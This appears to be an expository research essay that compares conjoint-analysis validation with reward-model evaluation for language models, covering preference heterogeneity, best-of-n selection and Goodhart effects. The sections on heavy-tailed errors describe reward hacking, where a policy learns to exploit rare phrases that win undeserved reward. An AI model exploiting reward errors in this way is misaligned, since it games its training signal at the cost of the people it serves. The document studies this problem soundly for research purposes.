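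*Product Launches with New Attributes* (Ellickson, Lovett and Ranjan, 2019) linked a conjoint survey to a long record of purchases by similar consumers. This improved predictions of what people bought months later and made it possible to estimate preferences for features not yet on the market. Past purchases show how survey answers relate to buying in general, but not how people will react to a feature nobody has sold. A forecast for a new feature therefore still depends on the survey, and on the assumption that people overstate or understate their interest in that feature about as much as in existing ones. Tastes can also change between the survey and the launch, especially for high-tech products.

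### What market shares leave out

A simulator can match market shares for the wrong reasons. Suppose people like two watches equally, but one is advertised much more and takes 60% of sales. A simulator with perfectly accurate partworths would predict 50/50 and be off by 10 points. A simulator that overrates the advertised watch's design could predict 60/40 and match sales exactly, and the watch's maker might then copy the design onto other watches for no benefit. Differences in distribution cause the same problem. Errors about individuals can also cancel in the total, as in the earlier example of silver and gold watches.

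Shares also don't measure how many people buy. Suppose a simulator predicts that 40 of 100 people will buy one watch and 20 will buy the other, but only 20 and 10 do. The shares among buyers are 67% and 33%, as predicted, but the firm earns half the revenue it expected.

Conjoint models can overstate what people will pay when respondents aren't spending their own money. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) combined studies that compared what people said they would pay with what they actually paid. Indirect methods, which include conjoint, overstated real willingness to pay by significantly more than direct questions did. The overstatement was also greater for more valuable products. A firm planning an expensive product should therefore check predicted sales volumes and prices as well as shares.

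### What would count as sales for a reward model?

For a language model, the closest equivalent to sales is what people do when they use it. They may copy an answer, rephrase the question, click a thumbs-down button or cancel a subscription. A developer could check whether answers the reward model scores higher lead to better outcomes on these measures.

Developers are better placed than firms to run such a test in one way, because they can randomly assign users to two versions of a language model at little cost, whereas a watchmaker can't put every design on sale. If the reward model predicts that people will prefer the first version's answers, users assigned to that version should be more likely to keep using it. Random assignment also keeps advertising and availability about the same for both groups, so they don't distort the comparison.

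Chatbot users' behaviour is a less direct sign of preference than a purchase. A shopper compares products and pays for one, while a chatbot user usually sees a single answer and pays nothing extra for it. Rephrasing a question could mean that the answer was bad or that it was interesting. Cancelling a subscription is more like a buying decision, but it reflects months of answers, the price and the competition, so it can't show which answers the reward model scored wrongly.

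Users may also be unable to judge the answers they get. Someone who asks who South Africa's president is and reads the outdated answer "Jacob Zuma" may leave satisfied, and the developer would see the same behaviour as after a correct answer. People also buy watches that later disappoint them, but the firm still earns the money it was trying to predict. A developer who wants answers to be true gets only part of what it wants when a user is satisfied with a false one.

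Like market shares, records of user behaviour cover only what people have been offered. They can show how a reward model performs on the current policy's answers, but once the developer trains the policy on that reward model, the policy will start giving different answers that the records don't cover.

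## How do the two tests treat people who disagree?

When a model wrongly predicts that someone will pick a silver watch over a gold one, the person may have chosen carelessly or may like gold more than most people do. Conjoint analysts try to tell these cases apart by estimating how much each respondent values each feature (their partworths). A standard reward model can't, because it gives an answer the same score whoever is asking.

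### Borrowing from other respondents

A dozen choices give little information about one person's partworths. If someone picks the silver watch every time, their answers fit a moderate liking for silver and an enormous one almost equally well. In the 1970s and 1980s, analysts usually avoided this problem by combining everyone's choices. Most now use hierarchical Bayes, which estimates each person's partworths from that person's choices and the pattern of preferences among the other respondents.

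Sawtooth Software's *The CBC/HB System for Hierarchical Bayes Estimation* (2021) describes a model with two levels. At the lower level, the usual logit formula turns each person's partworths into choice probabilities. At the upper level, the partworths $\beta_i$ of person $i$ come from a normal distribution with mean $\alpha$ and covariance matrix $D$:

$$\beta_i \sim \mathcal{N}(\alpha, D)$$

The software starts from rough values and updates $\alpha$, $D$ and every $\beta_i$ in turn, thousands of times, then averages the later results.

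The method pulls each person's estimate towards the average, and it pulls harder when the person's own answers are less informative. Suppose respondents value silver 0.4 more than gold on average, with a variance of 1 between people, and one person's choices alone suggest a value of 2.4. If that figure has an error variance of 1 as well, the two sources get equal weight and the estimate is 1.4. With three times as much data from the same person, the estimate would rise to 1.9. (This assumes normal errors. Choice data need the slower procedure above.)

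*Hierarchical Bayes Conjoint Analysis* explains that hierarchical Bayes allows shorter surveys. Older methods needed each respondent to judge more products than there were features, but hierarchical Bayes can work with fewer. According to Sawtooth Software, its first applications took up to two weeks on the fastest computers available to academics, while most datasets now take ten minutes or less.

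The pull towards the average can produce misleading estimates when people fall into distinct groups. If half of respondents value silver at +2 and the other half at −2, the average is zero, a value no respondent holds. In *Modeling Multimodal Continuous Heterogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, Chen, Iyengar and Iyengar (2017) first look for groups and then estimate individual preferences within each group. They use held-out data to decide how strong the pull should be. Their method predicted well in simulations and on three real datasets.

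### When a split looks like noise

Suppose that, for some question, 60% of users prefer a short answer and 40% prefer a long one. A reward model that scores the short answer higher matches the preference of 60% of users, the most that any single pair of scores can match. If the model scores the short answer 0.405 higher, it also predicts the 60/40 split exactly, so its calibration is perfect and its log loss is as low as a single pair of scores allows.

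The held-out pairwise accuracy test would give the same results whether 60% of people always preferred the short answer or every person picked it 60% of the time, although the two situations are very different for a developer.

| | Everyone picks the short answer 60% of the time | 60% always pick the short answer, 40% the long one |
|---|---|---|
| Overall share for the short answer | 60% | 60% |
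| Two different people disagree | 48% | 48% |
| One person, asked twice, disagrees with themselves | 48% | 0% |
| Best accuracy with one score for everyone | 60% | 60% |
| Best accuracy for a model that knows the person | 60% | 100% |

In the second situation, always giving the short answer satisfies 60% of users. Giving the short answer at random 60% of the time satisfies only 52%. Choosing the answer based on who is asking could satisfy everyone.

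Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices can't distinguish these cases, however many a developer collects. Asking the same person twice can. If the two answers count as +1 and −1, and $m_i$ is person $i$'s average answer, then

$$P(\text{two people disagree}) - P(\text{one person disagrees with themselves}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(m_i)$$

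The right-hand side measures lasting differences between people. It is zero in the first situation and 48 points in the second. The proof assumes that a person's second answer doesn't depend on the first, so lasting differences would look too large if people remembered their first answer.

Indifference can also produce a 60/40 split. If 20% of people want the short answer and the other 80% don't care and choose at random, the short answer gets 60%. Saravanan and colleagues show that developers can detect this by letting people decline to choose. They recommend also repeating questions, since neither method reveals everything by itself. Marketers already repeat holdout tasks to measure consistency, and doing the same would help developers decide whether personalization is worth attempting.

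Anonymous choices also hide how much people care. Suppose 60% of users value the short answer 2 points more, and 40% value the long one 4 points more. Under the logit formula, the short answer wins 54% of comparisons, but the long one's average utility is 0.4 higher. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) reports that nobody can learn the average reward from anonymous preferences when people differ. Standard training instead tends to favour answers with a high Borda count, meaning those that beat the alternatives most often.

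### When pooling distorts shares

Pooling people matters less if a firm only wants to forecast totals, but how much less depends on what people disagree about. Krieger, Green and Umesh (1998), in *Effect of Level of Disaggregation on Conjoint Cross Validations*, compared six models of how 128 business students evaluated sporty cars. The cars varied in model, price, fuel economy, colour, sound system and warranty. Each student rated 32 cars, and these ratings were used to fit the models. To test the models, the students also divided 100 points among the cars in sets of four, according to how likely they were to buy each one.

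Three of the models had separate partworths for each student. One used only the students' direct ratings of the features, one used only their ratings of whole cars, and one used both. The other three pooled the students into one, two and four groups, respectively.

The three individual models predicted better than the pooled and grouped models. The average correlation between a student's predicted and actual answers was 0.40 for the fully pooled model, between 0.40 and 0.60 for the models with two and four groups, and 0.60 for the individual model based on direct ratings alone. The other two individual models had higher correlations.

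Krieger and colleagues also compared what they call market share predictions. The mean error was 30 points with one group, 21 with two and 15 with four, and the two best individual models again had the smallest errors. But they averaged these errors over students, so mistakes about different students couldn't cancel as they do in the share error defined earlier. The figures show that pooled models were bad at predicting how each student would divide the points, but the models' errors in predicting total demand could have been smaller.

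Two earlier studies that Krieger and colleagues discuss did look at total shares, and in both, pooled and individual models predicted them about equally well. One concerned student apartments that differed in rent, number of bedrooms, distance from the university and safety. Nearly everyone prefers a lower rent and a safer building, so people differ only in how much each matters to them. In the car study, this was true only of price and fuel economy, whereas people who disagree about colour rank the colours in different orders.

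Suppose two apartments differ only in rent, and the lower rent is worth 1 point to half of the students and 3 to the rest. Applying the logit formula to each group gives the cheaper apartment 84% of choices overall. A model that uses the average value of 2 for everyone predicts 88%, only 4 percentage points too high.

Now suppose half of a watch's buyers value silver 2 points above gold, the other half value gold 2 points above silver, and the gold watch has a discount worth 1 point to everyone. The silver watch gets 39% of choices. Many people would pay extra for their favourite colour, but these opposite preferences cancel out in the average partworths. A model that uses those averages therefore predicts 27% for silver, which is 12 percentage points too low.

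Krieger and colleagues acknowledge that their students rated many cars relative to the number of partworths, which helped the individual models. They did not test hierarchical Bayes, which needs fewer answers per person.

### Red buses and blue buses

Pooling does more damage when a market contains close substitutes. Suppose half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus that differs only in colour, which nobody cares about. The drivers should keep driving and the bus riders should split between the two buses, giving shares of 50% for driving and 25% for each bus.

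A single logit model instead predicts that the car, the red bus and the blue bus will each get a third of the choices. The car and the red bus had equal shares, so they have equal utilities, and the blue bus has the same utility as the red one. Adding a bus that differs only in color therefore lowers the car's predicted share by 17 points, from 50% to 33%.

This happens because the logit formula fixes the ratio between any two options:

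$$\frac{P(i)}{P(j)} = \frac{e^{V_i}}{e^{V_j}} = e^{V_i - V_j}$$

No other option appears in the ratio, so adding one can't change it. Economists call this property the independence of irrelevant alternatives. It is reasonable when a new option takes customers from all the others in proportion to their shares, but a blue bus takes most of its riders from the red bus.

Conjoint simulators can make the same mistake, as the pooled model probably did with the round bottle in Orme and Heft's grocery study. In an example from Sawtooth Software's *Lighthouse Studio*, a product has a predicted share of 25%, and adding an exact copy raises the combined share to 40%. According to Sawtooth Software, this inflation of shares was a serious problem in 1998, when most analysts still used pooled models or models with a few segments. That year Bryan Orme proposed randomized first choice, a simulation method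 that reduces the predicted shares of products with many features in common.

Individual partworths remove most of the error, for the same reason they gave the round bottle a smaller gain. Suppose half the commuters value the car 4 points above a bus, and the other half value a bus 4 points above the car. When the blue bus arrives, the car's total share falls only from 50% to 49%.

### What a test made of pairs can't show

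Every pair of options in the bus example splits 50/50. The same would be true in a town where the three options were completely different from one another and equally popular.

| Options offered | The two buses are interchangeable | All three options are distinct |
|---|---|---|
| Car, red bus | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |
| Car, blue bus | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |
| Red bus, blue bus | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |
| Car, red bus, blue bus | 50 / 25 / 25 | 33 / 33 / 33 |

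If different people answer each question, the two towns can't be distinguished from pairwise choices, however many are collected. A single holdout task with all three options would show the difference, because about 300 of 600 respondents would choose the car in the first town, compared with about 200 of 600 in the second.

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove a general version of this for the probit model, in which utilities follow a normal distribution and can be correlated across options. A positive correlation means people who like one option tend to like the other. With three or more options, infinitely many combinations of averages and correlations give the same results on every pair. Choices of the best of three options identify a single combination, apart from the zero point and scale of utility, which no choices can reveal.

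An analyst can learn more from pairwise choices when they know who made each one. If the people who choose the red bus over the car also choose the blue bus over the car, the analyst can see the link between the buses without asking a three-way question. A conjoint survey made of pairs would show this link, but a reward-model test with one anonymous label per pair would not. RewardBench 2 offers four answers at a time, but its labels record which answer is correct rather than how people's choices divide among the four, so it can't show substitution either.

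Cherapanamjeri and colleagues tested how much the correlations help with prediction. Each model predicted which of two options a person would prefer, given that person's ranking of four others. In one simulation, where all options were equally popular but strongly correlated, a probit model trained on choices among three options was right 79% of the time. A probit model trained on pairs and an ordinary logit model were each right 50% of the time.

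The gains were much smaller on real preferences for sushi, jokes and films. The probit model was usually a few points more accurate when trained on choices among three options rather than pairs, but it rarely beat the logit model by more than a point. Some options in these datasets were more popular than others, a pattern a logit model can learn. The largest gain over the logit model was on a sushi dataset, where accuracy rose from 66% to 68%.

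Even that small difference changed a decision. The researchers used each model to choose a two-item sushi menu that would maximize the value each customer gets from their favourite item on it. Under the logit model, the best menu was fatty tuna and ordinary tuna, which appeal to many of the same people. Under the correlated model, sea urchin replaced the fatty tuna. Sea urchin divides opinion and tends to appeal to people who like tuna less. More people in the test data found their favourite sushi on the second menu. A firm launching two watches faces the same problem, because the two highest-scoring designs may compete for the same customers.

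Collecting choices among more options helps only if the model can use those choices properly. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on answers about whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 wrote brief answers and GPT-4 wrote more informative ones. A simulated group of annotators chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time.

When each training question offered one GPT-3.5 answer and one GPT-4 answer, the reward model was right on about 70% of test pairs. When each question offered one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, accuracy on the same test fell below 50%. The three GPT-4 answers were similar, so they split 70% of the choices, about 23% each, while the GPT-3.5 answer still received 30%. A logit model fitted to these choices therefore scores the brief GPT-3.5 answer higher. Training on pairs avoids this error, which helps explain why the usual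 training method works as well as it does despite its unrealistic assumption.

### A benchmark for individual users

Some developers now test whether reward models can predict what a particular person wants. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user. The source dataset lists what each user wanted the answer to cover. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that addressed those points and one that avoided them, and the reward model is correct if it scores the first answer higher.

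Human raters scored the answers from 1 to 5. On meeting the user's criteria, the preferred answers averaged 4.8 to 4.9 across the three subjects, and the rejected ones averaged about 1.5. The rejected answers also scored somewhat lower on general quality, although Ma and colleagues say that the answers differ only in how well they meet the criteria. For helpfulness, the rejected answers averaged 4.3 to 4.6 and the preferred ones 4.9 to 5.0.

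The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored between 72% and 76% depending on the subject, and 98% to 99% when given the user's criteria. The standard test gives models only the question and the two answers, with no information about the user, so their correct choices must come from general standards for a good answer or from incidental clues. A simple classifier based only on how often each answer used common words such as "the" and "of" reached 61% to 65%, though rewording the answers barely changed the reward models' accuracy.

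Giving standard reward models the user's past questions generally made them less accurate, because their training had not prepared them for this kind of information. They did better when another model first used the history to infer what the user wanted.

The benchmark also has only one user per question, so it never tests whether a model can satisfy two people who want opposite things. If it included each pair of answers twice, with users who prefer opposite answers, a model that scores answers the same way for everyone would get exactly half of those cases right. A model could then score above 50% only by using information about the user.

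Ma and colleagues also checked whether a reward model's accuracy on their benchmark predicts how well it works in use. They used each of six reward models to choose the best of 16 answers from a small language model and, separately, to train that small model by reinforcement learning. A larger language model then judged the results by each user's criteria. The table ranks the reward models from best to worst.

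| Reward model | Average accuracy | Accuracy rank | Best-of-16 rank | Reinforcement-learning rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 70.9% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Skywork-V2-8B | 68.5% | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Skywork-V2-1B | 66.9% | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Skywork-V2-3B | 66.8% | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| InternLM2-20B | 65.9% | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 54.4% | 6 | 2 | 2 |

The Spearman correlation measures how well two rankings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. The correlation between accuracy and the final results was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. Two earlier personalized tests, which other researchers had built from Chatbot Arena and PRISM data, had lower correlations: 0.09 each for best-of-16, and 0.03 and 0.14 for reinforcement learning.

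These correlations are weak, although Ma and colleagues call their benchmark a faithful predictor of results. If the six models were ranked at random, a correlation of at least 0.26 would occur about a third of the time, and one of at least 0.37 about a quarter of the time. Ma and colleagues defend the small number of models by noting that they measured each model's accuracy on hundreds of pairs. That makes the accuracy figures precise, but there are still only six models to compare.

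Most of the mismatch comes from one model, InternLM2-1.8B, which was barely better than chance on the benchmark but came second in both uses. Without it, the correlations would be 0.7 and 0.9, so a single model can change the conclusion. The comparison with the earlier tests also favours the new benchmark, because the final judging used that benchmark's questions and criteria.

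## Why does the best-scoring option tend to disappoint?

When a firm scores 48 watches and launches the one with the highest score, it usually gets a good watch whose score is too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse. Even if every estimate is right on average, the option with the highest estimate tends to be worth less than its estimate.

If three options are all truly worth zero and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. Someone who picks the option with that estimate therefore expects 0.85 on average and gets zero. The effect weakens when the options' true values differ, because the best option then tends to have the highest estimate. In a 2007 correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler put the average disappointment at 0.54 when the true values are 1 point apart and 0.07 when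 they are 3 points apart.

### The best of 100 answers

The same calculation works for best-of-n. Suppose the true value $V$ of a language model's answers is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The reward model's score is $S = V + E$, where the error $E$ has the same distribution and is independent of $V$.

The pairwise accuracy comes first. For two random answers, the difference in true value and the difference in score are both normal, with a correlation of $\rho = 1/\sqrt{2} = 0.707$. The probability that they have the same sign, so that the reward model ranks the pair correctly, is

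$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4} = 75\%$$

Now the developer draws 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51. Scores have a variance of 2, so the top score averages $2.51 \times \sqrt{2} = 3.55$. True value and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average half of any score is true value:

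$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid S = s] = \frac{s}{2}$$

The winning answer is therefore worth 1.77 on average, which is half its score, and the other half is error. A developer who could see the true values would choose an answer worth 2.51 on average.

| Answers drawn | Average top score | Average true value of the pick | Average true value of the best answer | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.17 |
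| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 | 0.95 |

The pairwise accuracy is 75% in every row, but the disappointment and the regret both grow with the number of answers.

Being disappointed by a choice is different from choosing badly, though. When the developer picks the top-scoring of 100 answers, that answer falls 1.77 points short of its score on average, but only 0.73 points short of the best answer. No other choice based on these scores would do better on average, because a higher score always means a higher expected value. The statistician Andrew Gelman writes in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the decision may be fine and the mistake is to believe the estimate that came with it. He agrees with a reader that the winner's curse has a similar structure. There, the lowest bidder for a contract has probably underestimated the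 cost and may lose money on it.

Believing the estimate can itself do harm. Bastani and colleagues (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, studied programs that assign refugees to places. When researchers used the same model to choose the assignments and to evaluate them, it showed gains of around 60% even if the true effect was zero. Published studies in this field have reported improvements of 22–75%. A firm does the same thing when it uses a conjoint simulator to pick a watch and then uses the simulator's predicted share as its sales forecast.

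Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy that pulls each estimate towards a prior expectation before the options are compared, and pulls harder on the less reliable estimates. In the example above, this halves every score, which corrects the forecast without changing the choice. But if some estimates are noisier than others, the adjustment can change the choice too. Suppose the prior mean is 0 with variance 1. Watch A has an estimate of 2.0 with an error variance of 3, and watch B has an estimate of 1.5 with an error variance of 0.5. The adjusted estimates are 0.5 for A and 1.0 for B, so B replaces A as the best-scoring option.

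Hierarchical Bayes already does this for each person's partworths in a conjoint study. But analysts usually leave the population average almost free to follow the data, so an error in the average preference for gold watches is corrected very little. The lack of correction matters less in a survey with many respondents.

### When a few errors are huge

With normal errors like these, pairwise accuracy determines how well best-of-n does. On average, the pick is worth a fraction $\rho$ of the best answer's value, and a developer can calculate $\rho$ from the accuracy. An accuracy of 75% gives 71% of the best answer's value, and 90% gives 95%. This relationship does not hold if a few errors are enormous.

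Suppose one answer in 100, whatever its quality, contains a phrase that earns a large undeserved bonus from the reward model. The bonus always exceeds 100 points. It exceeds 1,000 points in a tenth of cases, 10,000 in a hundredth, and so on. Only 2% of random pairs include such an answer, and the reward model gets about half of those right by luck, so its pairwise accuracy drops from 75% to 74.5%, a change few developers would notice.

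However, a batch of 100 answers has a 63% chance of including at least one with the bonus, which then wins regardless of its quality. The average true value of the pick falls from 1.77 to 0.65. With 1,000 answers, the average falls to zero, the same as choosing an answer at random. The developer would do best with 20 to 25 answers, but the average would still be only about 1.1.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the value grows, so extreme values are not very rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if scoring errors are independent of true value and heavy-tailed, with a sufficiently heavier tail than true value has, the average true value of answers above a score threshold falls back to the overall average as the threshold rises. If the errors have light enough tails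 and true value has no upper limit, that average instead keeps rising without limit.

A very high score can come from high value, large error, or some of both. If value and error are both normal, a score of 10 most likely comes from a value near 5 and an error near 5, because two draws of 5 are far more probable than one of 10 and one of 0. If errors are heavy-tailed, the score more likely comes from a single huge error, and the answer itself is probably ordinary.

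Laplace errors, whose tails shrink exponentially, are an intermediate case between normal and heavy-tailed errors. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) show in *Whether or Where?* that they make the gains from best-of-n level off. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, a correct answer has a true value of 1 and a wrong one 0, and the errors follow a Laplace distribution with scale 1. The pick will be correct at most 73% of the time, however many answers the developer draws. That figure would approach 100% with normal errors and eventually return to 50% with heavy-tailed ones.

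Gui and colleagues also give a formula for how much each part of the score distribution matters. Let $Q(u)$ be the average true value of answers at quantile $u$ of the scores, so that $Q(0.99)$ describes answers that outscore 99% of the others. The expected true value of the pick is

$$V_n = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du$$

The best-scoring of 64 answers comes from the top 1% of scores about half the time, compared with 2% of the time when there are only two answers. Steady improvement up to 32 answers is therefore weak evidence about what will happen at 1,000. In one simulation, the errors were technically heavy-tailed but close to normal, and best-of-n was still improving at 512 answers, the largest number tested.

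Even normal errors can cause a decline if they are larger for bad answers. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Drawing a second answer helps if a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one more than half the time, which is what pairwise accuracy measures. With many answers, the spread of the scores takes over. If correct answers have mean score $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and wrong answers have a lower mean $\mu_w$ but a larger standard deviation $\sigma_w$, the wrong answers catch up at roughly

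$$n^\star = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c - \mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w - \sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

Suppose two reward models both score correct answers 1 point higher than wrong ones on average, and the correct answers' scores have a standard deviation of 1. In the first model, the wrong answers' scores have a standard deviation of 1.25, so pairwise accuracy is 73% and the crossover $n^\star$ comes at about 3,000 answers. In the second, that standard deviation is 1.5, so accuracy is 71% and the crossover comes at about 7 answers. A test of pairwise accuracy would hardly separate the two models. Yano and colleagues describe $n^\star$ as a rough scale rather than the exact best number of answers.

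### Do real reward models have this problem?

Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random strings of text with each of two reward models, one based on the small model Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. They also used Starling to score 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model. The scores mostly looked close to normally distributed, although Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous. This suggests light-tailed errors, but only indirectly, because the researchers could see the scores and not the errors themselves. They also think real errors probably depend on true value, although several of their proofs assume the two are independent.

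Gui and colleagues tested this more directly, using problems with checkable answers. They tried 13 reward models on five sets of problems, which gave 65 cases. In 59 of them, the answers with the top eighth of scores were correct at least as often as average. The other six were all in code generation. Starling-7B was one of the worst, and its picks were correct 16.5 percentage points less often when it chose from 32 answers than when there was only one. The apparently normal scores that Kwa and colleagues found therefore don't guarantee that best-of-n will work. Across the 65 cases, the spread of the highest scores did not help predict where it would go wrong.

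Gui and colleagues tested how well different measures identified cases where drawing fewer answers would improve results. A measure of the top scores' quality ranked a case that needed a limit above one that didn't 98% of the time, and ordinary ranking accuracy did so 97% of the time. In these real cases, the reward models with bad top scores were mostly bad at ranking in general. The test stopped at 32 answers per problem, so it provides little evidence about rarer errors. Accuracy can also miss a failure in theory, and in one simulation best-of-n went wrong even though accuracy was 83%.

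Reinforcement learning could reach errors that would almost never appear in 32 samples. A KL penalty may not prevent this. Kwa and colleagues prove that when rewards are heavy-tailed, a policy can score arbitrarily high with almost no KL divergence from the starting model. Suppose the starting model writes a certain worthless answer once in a million attempts, and the reward model gives that answer 10,000 points. A policy that writes it once in a thousand attempts, and otherwise changes nothing, gains about 10 points of average reward. Its KL divergence is only about 0.006, compared with up to 1.8 for best-of-16. Kwa and colleagues add that training won't necessarily find such a policy, and that limiting the size of the reward prevents the problem.

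How the errors relate to the true value matters, as well as their shape. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also found that whether too much optimization is useless or harmful depends on the tails of the error distribution. A follow-up, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), drops the assumption that error and true value are independent. In one of its examples, the largest errors tend to occur where the true value is lowest, so optimizing the score drives the true value to zero, well below the average.

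### When is a low error rate enough?

A developer can get a guarantee from pairwise accuracy alone if the accuracy is very high. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, define the pairwise error $\varepsilon$ as the rate at which the reward model and the true standard disagree about two answers from the starting policy, with a half-point for a tie in only one of them. They measure results by win rate, the probability that the pick beats a fresh answer from the same policy. Compared with any other policy $\pi^*$, the regret of best-of-n is at most a constant times

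$$n\,\varepsilon \log(1/\varepsilon) + \text{coverage term}$$

The first part, which reflects the reward model's mistakes, grows with $n$, while the coverage term shrinks. The coverage term is large when $\pi^*$ often gives answers that the starting policy rarely writes, since even a perfect reward model can't pick an answer that never appears.

The factor of $n$ arises because best-of-n can't make any answer more than $n$ times as likely as it was at the start. Mistakes that affect 0.1% of ordinary pairs can therefore affect at most 1.6% of comparisons between the pick from a batch of 16 and a fresh answer, so the reward model can overstate the pick's win rate by at most 1.6 percentage points. With an error rate of 25%, the limit reaches 100 points at $n = 4$ and is no longer useful.

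The proof assumes that the test pairs come from the same policy that will generate the candidates. This is often false for public benchmarks, which use answers from many models. The developer also has to choose $n$ well, because too small a sample may contain no good answers, and too large a sample is likely to include bad answers that the reward model scores highly. Sriraman and Block show that, up to a logarithmic factor, no other way of sampling and scoring answers has a better worst-case guarantee. They also suggest picking at random from a fixed top fraction of the answers, such as the top tenth, so that drawing more answers does no harm.

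A good win rate doesn't ensure a good average outcome. Suppose a reward model always ranks one disastrous answer first but orders all other pairs correctly. If the policy writes that answer once in a thousand attempts, the pairwise error is 0.2%, and best-of-16 returns the disaster 1.6% of the time. This barely affects the win rate, but if the disaster has a true value of −10,000 and other answers are worth around zero, it lowers the average outcome by about 160 points. Sriraman and Block prove that no bound of this kind can hold for average reward. They argue that win rate is often the more natural goal because people supply only comparisons, which is reasonable for the tone of a chatbot but less so when one answer could cause serious harm.

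Current reward models are also too inaccurate for the guarantee to help much. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scored 92% on easy pairs, and even that 8% error rate gives no useful limit at $n = 16$. The results on checkable problems show that best-of-n usually does far better than this worst case, but the developer has to establish that by means other than the guarantee.

### Searching for the best product line

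Product designers face the same selection effect when they use conjoint estimates in a program that searches for the best set of products. *Robust Product Line Design* (Bertsimas and Mišić, 2016) studied such a search with data from a survey in which 330 respondents each compared 16 pairs of laptop bags. The bags could have any combination of nine features, such as a handle or a mobile-phone holder, and one of seven prices from $70 to $100, which gave 3,584 designs. The firm would sell five of these against three competing bags, which allowed about 5 quadrillion product lines. The program therefore started from a random line and swapped one bag at a time until no swap raised the predicted revenue. It repeated this from ten starting points and kept the best result.

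Bertsimas and Mišić first tested the case where the model has the right form but its estimates are off. They fitted models that divide customers into segments with different partworths, then refitted each one to 100 random resamples of the respondents. With eight segments, the best product line had a predicted revenue of $67.02 per customer, but only $51.60 under the least favourable of the 100 refitted models, a loss of 23%. With one segment, the loss was under 6%. More complex models tended to be more fragile because each partworth depended on fewer answers.

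To see what would happen if the model had the wrong form, they then compared the segment models with a first-choice model that has separate partworths for each respondent. The table shows each line's predicted revenue per customer under each model. The last row is for a line designed to do well under all three models.

| Line designed for | Revenue under first-choice model | Revenue under 3-segment model | Revenue under 12-segment model |
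|---|---|---|---|
| First-choice model | $72.82 | $55.74 | $56.39 |
| 3-segment model | $40.98 | $65.34 | $61.32 |
| 12-segment model | $48.49 | $62.93 | $65.80 |
| All three models | $63.69 | $63.43 | $63.38 |

The product line optimized for the 3-segment model loses 37% of its expected revenue if customers behave as in the first-choice model. A comparison of the two models' lines shows why. The 3-segment line consists of five bags at $100, while the first-choice line includes an exact copy of the competitor's $100 bag for $95. That $5 discount is enough to take all of the competitor's customers if everyone always buys the bag with the highest utility, but it attracts far fewer if people choose with some randomness. The recommendation therefore depends on how randomly people choose, which is the least certain part of the model.

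These are worst cases, and all the revenues are forecasts from models fitted to one survey, so they don't show what a typical firm loses. Bertsimas and Mišić cite an earlier study by Belloni and colleagues in which random errors in the partworths reduced revenue by only 2–5% from what the firm expected.

More accurate partworth estimates don't always produce more accurate revenue forecasts. *Optimal product line designing* (Paetz, Steiner and Hruschka, 2021) simulated 312 respondents with known partworths, estimated those partworths from their choices and searched for the product line with the highest revenue. The estimates had an average correlation of 0.92 with the true values. When people within a segment differed more, the correlation was 0.89 instead of 0.94, but the error in the revenue forecast was 17% lower. The search method mattered more. Designing the whole line at once gave an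 average revenue error of 1,976, compared with 3,107 for designing one product per segment and combining them. Because all the correlations were high, the study can't show what happens when the estimates are poor.

### What robust designs cost

The last line in the laptop bag table comes from robust optimization. The designer lists the models that could plausibly be true and chooses the line whose lowest revenue across them is as high as possible. If $R(L, m)$ is the revenue of line $L$ under model $m$, the designer solves

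$$\max_{L} \; \min_{m} \; R(L, m)$$

The robust line earns at least $63.38 under every model, while the other three lines earn as little as $55.74, $48.49 and $40.98. However, it never earns the most under any model. It earns 13% less than the best line if the first-choice model is correct, and 3–4% less if either of the other models is correct.

The cost depends on which models the designer includes, since implausible ones can make the firm guard against things that won't happen. Bertsimas and Mišić therefore also tried maximizing a weighted average of expected and worst-case revenue. In the eight-segment example, some product lines had almost the same expected revenue as the best one and much higher worst-case revenue.

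Uncertainty about individual respondents can be handled in a similar way. A common goal is to design the product that the most respondents would choose over what they have now. Suppose watch A scores 0.1 points above the current watch for each of 60 respondents, and watch B scores 2 points above it for each of 50. A search for the highest count would pick A, even though its supporters are almost indifferent. If each margin has a normal error with a standard deviation of 1, only about 32 of A's 60 supporters really prefer it, compared with 49 of B's 50.

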